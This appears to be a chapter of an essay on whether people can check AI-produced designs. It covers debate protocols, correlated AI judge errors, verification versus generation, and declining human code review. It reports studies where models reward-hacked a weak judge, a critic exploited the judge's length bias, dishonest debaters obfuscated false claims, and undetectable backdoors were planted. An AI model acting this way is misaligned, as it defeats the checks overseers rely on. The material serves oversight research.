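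*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) shows how this might work for software. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first system defends the value by tracing the function step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, where the function calls ready-made code from a library, and says that this code behaves differently. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can now settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the program.

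Chess illustrates why a weak judge might be enough. Working out whether White can force a win from a given position may require considering more games than anyone could study. But if two perfect players finish the game, a child who knows the rules can see who won. Irving and colleagues make this precise with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time can directly check answers to problems in a class called NP, where a correct answer comes with a short proof. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class most computer scientists believe is much larger.

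The theorem holds only if the judge answers the last small question correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal analyses of debate treat a person's judgments as correct by definition, although a real person may make a mistake when checking. For example, an engineer might look up the library version on the wrong server, and the dishonest side would win.

### How well debate has worked

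Debate somewhat improved human judges' accuracy in one test. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people to choose between a true statement and a false one on scientific and technological topics that few of them would know well. For some participants, two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for one statement each, in three turns of at most 100 words, and the participants chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Other participants questioned a single copy that argued for one of the statements, whether or not it was true. Their accuracy showed no real change, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

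The debate result is weaker than it looks. The researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, and the judges' initial accuracy was below the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. A debate that merely confused them into guessing would also have raised their score. After the debates, they beat chance by less than eight percentage points, which is a small margin for deciding whether to trust a refrigerant. The judges' confidence helped somewhat in identifying correct judgments. Carro and colleagues found that three-quarters of the judgments made with at least 85 percent confidence after a debate were right, but these were only 28 percent of all judgments.

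AI judges matter too, because people could not judge millions of debates. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from about 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, although that drop could be due to chance.

Debate may be more useful for training AI systems than for reaching single verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker Google model without an answer key as the judge. When the judge simply read each solution and rewarded the ones it accepted, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that looked right, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

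The researchers then added a critic that argued against each solution. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge stayed reliable for much longer with the critic. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the real answers. The gain at the peak is small, but accuracy did not then collapse. This matters more, because on problems without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

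In early runs, however, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but they think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless someone restricts them. But a word limit can also keep a critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that an AI critic improved an AI judge's verdicts on programming and logic problems for three of five pairs of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a firm could test for both conditions before relying on an AI critic.

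### A flaw that neither side can find

A dishonest debater can sometimes win, even when both sides know its claim is false, by breaking the claim into so many hard pieces that its opponent can't find the false one. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Beth Barnes described it in 2020, after it came up in experiments with human debaters.

Suppose an AI debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is actually the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the claim is false, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and neither debater can find them. The dishonest debater splits its claim into two, that there is no factor in the lower half of the possible range and that there is none in the upper half. The opponent knows that one of these statements is false but has to guess which. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen half in the same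 way. After ten guesses, the opponent has about one chance in a thousand of still having a range that contains the factor. By the time the range is short enough for the judge to search, it almost certainly contains no factor, so the dishonest debater wins.

A system could use the same trick to defend the claim that a refrigerant won't wear out the seals, splitting it into 400 claims about separate chemical reactions, one of which is false. The judge can't reject every long argument, because an honest case for a good refrigerant might also need 400 steps.

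An earlier protocol avoided the problem by making debaters write out their whole argument in a form that people could judge. For software, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, which loses much of the benefit of debate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different game between a *prover* and an *estimator*. The prover splits its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator says how likely each is to be true. The prover must then argue that one of these probabilities is too high or too low, and the next round is about that argument. In the example of the prime number, the estimator can say that the factor is equally likely to be in either half. A prover that doesn't know where the factor is can't show that this estimate is wrong, so the false claim fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average without needing much more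 computing power than its opponent.

A drawback of the game is that it rejects some correct arguments. To win, an honest prover needs a *stable* argument, meaning that small changes in the probabilities do not change the conclusion. If an argument has 100 independent steps that must all hold, and the estimator gives each step a 99.9 percent chance, the whole argument has a 90 percent chance of being right. At 99 percent per step, the chance is only 37 percent. A correct argument could therefore fail because of a small, reasonable doubt about each step. A programmer could do better by supplying many overlapping tests, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them.

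The case for the invented refrigerant would probably fail, because its stability depends on a compound that nobody can explain. That would be the safe outcome, but if the blend was good, it would mean losing a useful refrigerant. An earlier version of the paper behind the theory had a mistake in its main theorem, which three of its authors later found and fixed.

### Which research to hand over first

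People who want AI systems to check designs need some reason to think those systems are doing what people intend. Alignment research tries to find such reasons, and AI systems may end up doing most of it. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that whether they can do so safely depends heavily on how people can judge the results.

Work is easiest to judge when a number measures its success, such as a model's score at predicting text. What Carlsmith calls normal science is the next easiest, since experiments or mathematics show whether an idea holds up. Physicists and biologists have a good record of settling disagreements this way. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and forecasting, people can only think and argue, and they often keep disagreeing. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating experiments on AI models, which researchers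 can run quickly and repeat. The harder part is work such as imagining new threats or deciding whether all the evidence shows that a system is safe.

Carlsmith would therefore automate the experiments first and use them to find better ways of judging everything else. For instance, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce those results with the model's help. Or they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI help lets readers find ones they had missed.

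Carlsmith considers it an open question how far debate and decomposition can go. He doubts that a huge team of casual online workers could evaluate new string theory, even with AI systems debating it in front of them. Human physicists may one day be in the same position with physics produced by AI.

Carlsmith's categories depend on what evidence people have when they must judge, not on the subject. Fifteen years of use would show how long the refrigerant lasts. A regulator who has to decide this year can run some experiments but must otherwise rely on arguments, much as a forecaster does.

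### Wrong answers from honest researchers

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), a group at the UK government's AI Security Institute, are less hopeful. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, they argue that AI systems doing alignment research could produce "compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments" even if they have no hidden aims and sabotage nothing. The group includes Geoffrey Irving, who helped to invent debate.

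Under one plan, a developer has its current AI agents study the next model and helps them write a safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys the model, which then helps assess its successor. An early mistake could therefore affect every later generation.

Individual pieces of research can introduce errors. Nobody can safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster to see what it does, so researchers measure substitutes, such as whether it answers questions honestly in a test. Someone then has to judge how well the test predicts behaviour in the real world. There are no known correct answers to check that judgment against, and people may be systematically wrong. AI agents that learn from human judgments will pick up the same errors.

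Bowkis and colleagues also find judgment calls in work that looks clear-cut. An agent that runs safety tests has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret a transcript. This is a problem for Carlsmith's plan to begin with experiments, although Carlsmith agrees that combining the evidence into a safety case is partly conceptual.

Science usually recovers from poor judgment. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Their error did little harm in the meantime, but a developer who wrongly believes a dangerous model is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

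Researchers can also make errors when they combine their findings, even if each finding is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next model is safe. If researchers treat the papers as independent, the danger looks very small. But all ten may rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten fail together, and the risk is much higher than the researchers estimated.

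### Five checkers with one blind spot

The same problem arises when several AI systems check one design. Suppose each of five checkers misses 10 percent of serious flaws. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss a particular flaw is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. Now suppose half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot that all five share. The blind spot covers 5 percent of flaws, and nobody catches those. Each checker's remaining misses are spread over the other 95 percent of flaws, so it misses about 5.3 percent of them. The chance that all five miss a flaw becomes

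0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053⁵ ≈ 0.05

or one in 20. That is 5,000 times as high, although no single checker has become any worse. The second checker brings the figure down from 10 percent to about 5.3, and the other three hardly change it. A thousand more checkers with the same blind spot would still leave it at 5 percent. But a laboratory test that caught half the flaws in the blind spot would cut it to 2.5 percent.

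Real AI systems do share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges decide which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the judges err on exactly the same cases. For *n* judges with average correlation *ρ*, the equivalent number of independent judges is

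n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

By this formula, ten judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies were each right more than 90 percent of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the same formula, the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges.

So buying checkers from several companies may add less protection than a regulator would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a much larger group of models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

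Adding weaker models can help, but not always. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker judges to six leading ones, the equivalent number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of the three leading models from different companies was slightly more accurate than a vote of all eleven. These experiments used short questions, so the correlation could be higher or lower for checkers that look for flaws in a refrigerant.

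### Why people might miss more of AI's mistakes

Human researchers also make mistakes and share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that AI's errors will be harder to spot:

1. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval. Training tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the ones that remain are mostly those they miss.
2. AI systems make mistakes that no person would. An agent might give a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test, and a reviewer might never think to look at the name.
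3. Copies of one model have the same training, so their research is likely to go wrong in the same places.
4. AI systems can write far more papers than people can. Reviewers will have to hurry, and they will find it harder to notice that hundreds of findings rest on one assumption.
5. Some arguments may use concepts that people can't follow at all, in which case no reviewer could find the error.

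The first reason seems the most worrying, because more training could make it worse. Human scientists also want to please reviewers, but they haven't been through millions of training adjustments toward that goal. These are arguments, not measurements, so we can still only guess how much worse AI research would be. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment in which one team has an AI system hide errors in a body of research, and another team tries to find them with AI help.

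They don't think existing forms of debate solve the problem. Debate usually breaks a claim into deductive steps, on the assumption that one person can judge each step correctly. But a safety assessment breaks into probabilities that depend on one another, and experts may disagree even about the small questions. They want new protocols that handle these dependencies. They also suggest having an AI agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check.

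Their argument is about alignment research, where people can't safely learn from failure as they can with a faulty kettle. The refrigerant is closer to the alignment case. A regulator can use the flaws that AI checkers report in it. If one checker warns that the blend will eat through a certain kind of seal, for example, chemists can put that seal in the blend and find out. But the regulator should be wary if all five checkers find nothing wrong, because the blend may be safe or may have a flaw in the blind spot.

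## Whether a design is easier to check than to produce

People who rely on tests, proofs or AI checkers expect that checking a design will take less skill and effort than producing it. If they are wrong, a society that could not have produced a design probably can't check it either, and has much more reason to wait until somebody understands it. Christiano, who helped invent debate and iterated amplification, thinks checking is easier often enough for people to hand a great deal of work to AI. Wentworth thinks it isn't easier for some of the properties that matter most.

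### Why checking looks easier

A Sudoku puzzle is a grid of 81 squares, some of which already contain digits. The solver must fill in the rest so that each row, column and 3-by-3 box contains every digit from 1 to 9. Anyone can check a finished grid in a few minutes by going through these 27 groups. Finding the solution is harder. With 51 blank squares, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁸ ways to fill them. A good solver rules out nearly all of these without trying them, but a difficult puzzle can still take an hour.

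Sudoku is in NP because a filled-in grid is a short proof of its own correctness. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, but nobody has proved this conjecture, written P ≠ NP. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 narrowed the gap between solving and checking 3-SAT puzzles but did not close it.

In much of ordinary life, too, checking something seems easier than producing it. Christiano points out that reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and that people who can't program can still tell whether software is useful to them. The same is true of the refrigerant, since no chemist would have thought of adding the fourth compound, but the laboratory could measure how well the blend cools.

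### Programs that halt

Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that a biased sample makes checking seem easier than producing. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so P ≠ NP supports only the claim that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation".

Wentworth's counterexample is a program that halts, or eventually finishes. Writing one is easy, since a program can just print "hello" and stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program halts. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite, running forever if the answer is "halts" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". The procedure would be wrong about that program, so it can't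 exist. Scientific American's *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?* gives a similar proof.

The example refutes the claim that checking is always easier, but it doesn't show that any particular program is hard to check. Turing's result is about a single procedure that must work for every program. Anyone can see that the "hello" program halts, and one commenter on Wentworth's essay notes that the same is true of any program without loops or recursion.

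Another commenter objects that in Wentworth's example, the programmer gives no reason to believe that the program halts. Such a reason can make checking easy. The newsletter Computer Things explains that a programmer can supply a number of steps with the program, and the checker can run the program for that many steps to see whether it has stopped. This fails only if the number is too large for anyone to finish the run.

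### Asking for another design

Christiano replies to the halting example that a buyer can send back whatever is hard to check. Suppose the buyer wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one that is 6.000001 inches tall. Checking it would require very precise instruments, and perhaps a better definition of "tall", but the buyer can simply ask for a taller pile. Likewise, a buyer who wants a program that halts can say "try again" when given one that will halt only if there is a contradiction in arithmetic.

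Wentworth answers that sending back doubtful designs works for borderline cases but not against an adversary, who will look for designs that fool the buyer without raising doubts. A commenter in the later discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* makes a similar distinction. The risk is small when reviewers can't tell whether a design is right, because they can reject it or ask for an explanation, but larger when they feel sure and have overlooked something. The commenter thinks such oversights are rare with good reviewers, but grants that bugs still get past them.

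So Christiano's reply shows that nobody has to accept a design just because an AI system proposed it, but not that buyers will recognize the designs they ought to reject. A buyer who rejects everything hard to check also gives up some of the best designs, as Christiano acknowledged in the example of the particle accelerator.

Asking again works better if the buyer also says what kind of design would be acceptable. Suppose chemists can predict how 200 compounds will age inside an air conditioner. A chemist designing a refrigerant needs only one good blend and can look for it among those 200. A chemist checking an AI system's proposals needs a way to judge any blend it submits, and the system may choose from millions of compounds unless the buyer has limited it to the 200.

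A checker can regain the designer's advantage by accepting only blends of the 200 compounds. Most websites restrict visitors in a similar way, as a commenter on Wentworth's first essay observes. They don't let visitors post raw HTML, the code behind web pages, because it is hard to verify that a given piece is harmless. Instead, they offer a simpler formatting language in which visitors can't write anything dangerous. Verifiability-first engineering applies the same idea to AI designs.

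### Finding a flaw and ruling out all flaws

Wentworth and Christiano also disagree about how much a checker has to catch. Wentworth argues that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors. If missing an error carried the death penalty, he says, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replies that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that people can delegate work to AI as long as bad work has a "meaningful probability of being caught".

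That standard is enough for fraud, because the prospect of prison deters people. It can't deter an honest mistake, and a 50 percent chance of catching a flaw that would poison a city offers little reassurance. The standard does protect fairly well against an AI system that keeps producing bad designs. If checkers have an even chance of catching each flawed design, and a system produces ten, the chance that all ten get through is one in 1,024. People would probably learn that they should stop using the system, although the first few designs might already be in use by then.

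Christiano adds that AI can help search for flaws. It may be extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but it is usually easy to confirm a correct report of one. Debate is based on the same idea. A commenter points out that even if people fix every problem an AI system reports, they still need a reason to believe the system when it says none remain.

An engineer can confirm that a certain input crashes a program by running the program on that input. Confirming that no input crashes it is much harder, because the engineer has to rule out every one. If the input is a 64-bit number, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possibilities, and trying a billion a second would take 585 years. *A Note on the Hardness of Verifying and Generating Reductions* (2026) makes this more exact for programs that translate one kind of problem into another, showing that checking such a program is right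 on every input adds a layer of difficulty to that of the problems themselves. A formal proof can sometimes cover every input at once, but someone has to find it.

Christiano asked for an example of software with a vulnerability that people find hard to recognize even after someone explains it. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano answered that in software the facts can come out anyway, because anyone who claims to have found a hole can break in through it. Christiano had also looked at entries to a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and judged that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. This is some evidence for Christiano's view, at least where a flaw can be demonstrated on demand, which is not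 possible for a seal that will fail in its sixth year.

### The goods in Wentworth's house

Wentworth's other evidence comes from consumer products. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth considers household items such as a keyboard, a desk and a refrigerator, and predicts that research into any of them would usually reveal defects that make life worse and would have been worth paying to remove. Buyers don't notice these defects, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. For instance, a badly placed screen makes people hold their necks at an awkward angle, but they adjust without thinking and don't know why their necks hurt later. Wentworth and Christiano had earlier argued about single-hose portable air conditioners, which blow some of the room's air outdoors and so draw warm air in through gaps elsewhere. A buyer who stands in the cold breeze may never notice the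 warm air coming in.

Several commenters reply that this shows only that checking isn't easy, whereas Christiano claims it is easier than producing. One of them can tell that a water bottle doesn't leak but has no idea how to make one. Another gives little weight to hidden defects in a refrigerator unless Wentworth can also show that building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Christiano did not join this discussion. One commenter denies that Christiano thinks checking is generally easy, citing his view that it is hard to verify in hiring whether someone is good at the job.

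A design can be easier to check than to produce, but someone who relies on it needs the check to be good enough, however hard the design was to produce. The comparison also changes when AI produces the designs. Suppose a chemist needs 2,000 hours to develop a refrigerant and 200 hours to check one. If an AI system proposes 50 blends a week, checking each week's blends takes 10,000 hours, which is full-time work for 250 chemists.

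Wentworth also argues that buyers often can't state what they want. Nobody could write a test that only the best refrigerator for the buyer's long-term values would pass. Even a mathematical proof that a refrigerator was the best would not help, because buyers don't understand their own values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are right. Designers face this difficulty of writing a specification as much as checkers do. Another commenter thinks people can judge whether a situation is good for them much more easily than they can bring it about. That seems true of a comfortable chair, but less so of a career or a city's transit system.

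As another commenter observes, which refrigerator is best isn't a mathematical problem until someone defines "best", so NP and the halting problem have little bearing on it. The same is true of most questions about the refrigerant, which depend on chemistry that nobody has worked out.

### Honest errors and planted flaws

Accidental faults are usually scattered, which helps the reviewer. Suppose a program contains 20 faults in random places, and a reviewer has time to study a tenth of the code and will recognize any fault there. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent, and one is enough to warn the reviewer that the program needs more work. If a saboteur has planted a single flaw in an otherwise clean program, the chance of finding it is 10 percent, and lower still if the saboteur can guess which parts reviewers read. Christiano agrees that planted flaws are hard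 to find because an attacker can concentrate on one place while a defender has to cover everything.

A saboteur may also know something that the checker doesn't. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but there is no publicly known way to confirm in a reasonable time, from the 600-digit product alone, that it has exactly two prime factors. The designer can prove this by revealing the primes, but a dishonest designer can keep them secret.

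Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains an AI model can plant some flaws that no efficient test will find. The theorem applies to trained models, not molecules, but it matters to anyone who designs or checks molecules with a model from a supplier they don't trust.

The assumptions are that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program, which is also why people can't forge digital signatures. AI systems put some of these assumptions under strain in 2026:

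- In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, without affecting any system in use.
- In November, the company published a quantum attack on certain lattice problems, which involve finding particular points in a regular grid with hundreds of dimensions. New US encryption standards depend on these problems. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations against even the weakest version of the standards, and Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream lattice systems for ordinary computers.
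- In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had helped their researchers find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not disclose which, but they said the new standards were unaffected.

Cryptographers call a scheme broken even when the known attacks on it are far from practical, and Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the lattice standards remained unbroken even by that definition. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had also led to somewhat faster attacks on structured lattices by ordinary computers, but these still take too long to count as efficient. So the general assumption behind the theorem still stood in early December 2026. It requires only that some suitable hard problems exist, so it can hold even if one scheme fails. But nobody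 has proved it, and a proof would also establish that P ≠ NP.

The theorem therefore relies on the same gap found in Sudoku, where checking a solution is easier than finding one. Anyone who knows about the planted flaw can demonstrate it at once, but there is no efficient way to find it without that knowledge. If solving problems in NP were as easy as checking solutions, this way of hiding flaws would fail.

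Cryptography also shows how experts check a claim they can't prove. They attack a scheme for years and come to trust it if it survives. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that such stress-testing makes cryptography stronger. But Anthropic and OpenAI note that the weaknesses they found had always existed, so people had relied on the flawed cryptography since it came into use.

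### How checking has gone so far

Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that software engineers need to understand a program better when they work with AI than when they work without it. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change probably won't work. But if an AI-written change has already passed the automatic tests, a reviewer can approve it without understanding it, and may not realize that they don't understand it. Spinellis thinks inexperienced programmers are especially at risk, because they lack the skills they would need to notice what they are missing.

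Spinellis also thinks AI's mistakes are harder to see than people's. People make errors through things like a slip of attention or a misread specification, and a reviewer who thinks differently can often spot them, but AI-written code tends to look right even when it is wrong. Spinellis argues this from psychology and from how language models work, and doesn't count how many faults reviewers miss. The arguments do suggest how checking could end up harder than producing, since programmers learn how a program works by writing it and reviewers must learn it another way.

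Research has a similar problem. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that carry out research and concludes that "artifact generation consistently outpaces verification". One such system produced 100 papers in 228 hours, or nine and a half days. If an expert needed one working day to check each paper, checking them all would take about five months.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 research systems, mostly in computing, and found that 83 percent came with published code. Only 38 percent came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run, and only 38 percent had a reported way of checking whether results were new. Much of this gap reflects what developers choose to publish, and a developer who has kept the logs can easily release them. But nine of the systems could run the whole cycle of research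 and revision by themselves, and only one of those, which predates language-model agents, had an outside check on its results built into the cycle.

Ding and colleagues also describe a case in which making compounds was easier than confirming what they were. An automated laboratory called A-Lab synthesized dozens of inorganic compounds, but other scientists later questioned whether it had identified them correctly.

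Having an AI system grade its own work would be easier, but may not be reliable. ChemCrow is a 2023 system that gives a language model expert chemistry tools. Its developers, cited by Ding and colleagues, reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when acting as its own evaluator. Newer models may well judge better, but a model might still favour its own output. So it would be unwise to let the system that designed the refrigerant decide whether its blend is better than a chemist's.

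### Cheap, costly and unavailable checks

Ding and colleagues rank the ways of checking a result. Formal proof checkers come first, followed by computer-run tests and physical experiments, with human judgment and the opinions of AI models near the bottom. The effort needed to check a design depends on what people want to know about it, so a single design can appear at several levels of the ranking.

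| Checking is | Examples | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | A finished Sudoku, a formal proof, a reported bug, the cooling power of a refrigerant | A quick procedure that people already trust |
| Costly | A long program by an unfamiliar author, a hundred AI-written papers, how a new material ages | Months of expert work, or years of waiting |
| Unavailable | Some planted flaws in trained models, kinds of harm that nobody has thought of, whether a product serves values that the buyer can't state | A method that nobody has, and in some cases a method that can't exist |

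The refrigerant belongs in all three rows. Chemists can easily measure how well it cools and whether it burns. Finding out whether it will last fifteen years takes a long time, because they lack the theory to interpret a faster test. They cannot check for harms that nobody has thought to look for.

A regulator who has to decide this year can complete only the quick checks, which don't cover the claims most likely to matter. But the regulator can follow Christiano's advice, send the blend back, and ask for one made from compounds whose ageing chemists can predict. The new blend would probably use more electricity, but its ageing would be quicker to check.

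## How much people still check, and proposals to require it

Even a quick check helps only if someone does it. A regulator can send back a risky blend and ask for a more predictable one only as long as its staff read what manufacturers submit and can tell the two apart. Several writers have argued that people will check less as machines improve, and that decisions will pass to the machines without anyone choosing to hand them over.

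### A drift that nobody chooses

Many technologists first met this argument in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a magazine article by Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems. The article quotes a passage about intelligent machines that Joy had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Joy didn't learn until he turned the page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous but saw some merit in the reasoning.

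Kaczynski considered what would happen if machines could do everything better than people. He thought humanity "might easily permit itself to drift into a position of such dependence" that it would have to accept whatever the machines decided. He did not expect people to give up power deliberately, or machines to seize it. People would let machines make more decisions because the results were better. Eventually, the decisions needed to keep society running would be too complex for people to make, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. He also described an alternative in which a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else.

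Joy took his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis and asked about Kurzweil's prediction that people would merge with robots. Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. That is not very reassuring if people drift into dependence by getting used to each change.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already explained part of the process in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about people who supervise automated industrial plants. They lose their skill because they no longer run the plant by hand, yet they have to take over when the automation fails, which is when the work is hardest. The most reliable systems give operators the least practice, so these systems may need the most investment in training. The first supervisors had at least learned the job manually, and Bainbridge warned that later generations would lack that experience.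 She also argued that if a computer makes the decisions because it is faster and can weigh more factors than a person, the person can't check them in real time.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extended the argument to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people have less power to object. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power. People's loss of power in one area can also speed up its loss in another, for example when firms that hardly employ anyone use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them.

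These are arguments rather than measurements. People can also depend on a system and still control it. Switching off a country's electricity grid would kill many people, but the country can still replace coal plants with wind farms because many engineers understand grids and can compare the options. Kaczynski's prediction is more worrying where people become unable to make such decisions themselves, and Bainbridge's account of lost skill shows how that could happen.

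### From better results to empty approval

Suppose an air-conditioner manufacturer employs five chemists, who each work 2,000 hours a year, and a thorough check of one refrigerant takes 200 hours. The drift could take five steps:

1. In the first year, an AI system proposes 50 blends. The chemists check them all thoroughly and find that the best are better than their own.
2. The firm naturally asks for more, and by the third year the system proposes 1,000.
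3. The chemists now have ten hours for each blend, so they read the system's summary and repeat a measurement or two.
4. After several years they have forgotten much of what they knew, and the newest recruits have never designed a blend or checked one thoroughly.
5. The firm still requires a chemist's signature on every blend. The chemist signs because the system has nearly always been right and no objection comes to mind.

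Review comes under pressure because it becomes the slowest part of the work once AI speeds up the writing. If a job takes eight hours to write and two to review, and AI cuts the writing to half an hour, review takes up four-fifths of the remaining time. A manager who wants to go even faster has little else to cut. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

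A written explanation from the AI system may not help at the last step. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) distinguishes words that help a supervisor understand a decision from words that merely get the supervisor to approve it, and notes that the same sentence can do either. Lumbroso cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

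People choose to delegate work to AI, though probably nobody chooses to lose the ability to take it back. The managers in this example asked for 1,000 blends, and at AI laboratories handing over the work is partly an open aim. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a scale of AI adoption published by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Cherny placed Anthropic on step 3 and "pushing toward 4", where AI agents start most of the work and people "monitor by exception".

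### Whether people review less

Bodkin and colleagues examined whether people were reviewing code less on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. When a programmer proposes a change there, others can comment on particular lines before somebody merges it into the project. The researchers studied 2,135 projects from 224 organizations that develop AI, and compared the first three months of 2024, before AI agents were in common use, with the nine months to June 2026.

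By the end, about 17 percent of proposed changes carried traces of AI tools. This is a minimum, because many tools leave no trace. The median regular contributor submitted 183 percent more code than in early 2024. Contributors with no detected AI use also more than doubled their output, so either much AI use went undetected or something besides AI also raised output.

Dividing the study's monthly totals gives the averages per change in the last two columns:

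| Changes | Period | Share that another person reviewed | Comments per 1,000 lines | Lines per reviewed change | Comments per reviewed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI traces | Early 2024 | 77% | 4.0 | 366 | 1.45 |
| No AI traces | June 2026 | 79% | 1.8 | 603 | 1.10 |
| AI traces | June 2026 | 71% | 1.4 | 772 | 1.11 |
| From very busy accounts | Early 2024 | 49% | 1.8 | 228 | 0.42 |
| From very busy accounts | June 2026 | 20% | 0.8 | 732 | 0.59 |

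People reviewed about the same share of ordinary changes as before. Their comments per thousand lines fell by more than half, mostly because the changes got longer. The average reviewed change grew by about two-thirds and received about a quarter fewer comments. Changes with AI traces were longer than the others but received as many comments each. The line counts also include automatically generated files, which few reviewers would read.

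Fewer comments per line do not necessarily mean more defects, because a reviewer may read every line and have nothing to say, or the author may have used AI to fix the obvious mistakes first. Bodkin and colleagues did not count defects, but they cite a 2014 study in which participation in code review predicted how many defects were found after release. That finding is a reason for concern, though the study predates AI agents.

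The very busy accounts each merged at least 300 changes in some quarter of the study, usually with the help of automation. The share of their work that was reviewed fell from 49 percent to 20 percent, but much of that fall comes from projects that were new or newly active. Among projects that were active throughout, the share was still 44 percent in June 2026, after dipping to 29 percent in February. The study is decent evidence that each line of code gets less human attention, but weak evidence that people miss more problems.

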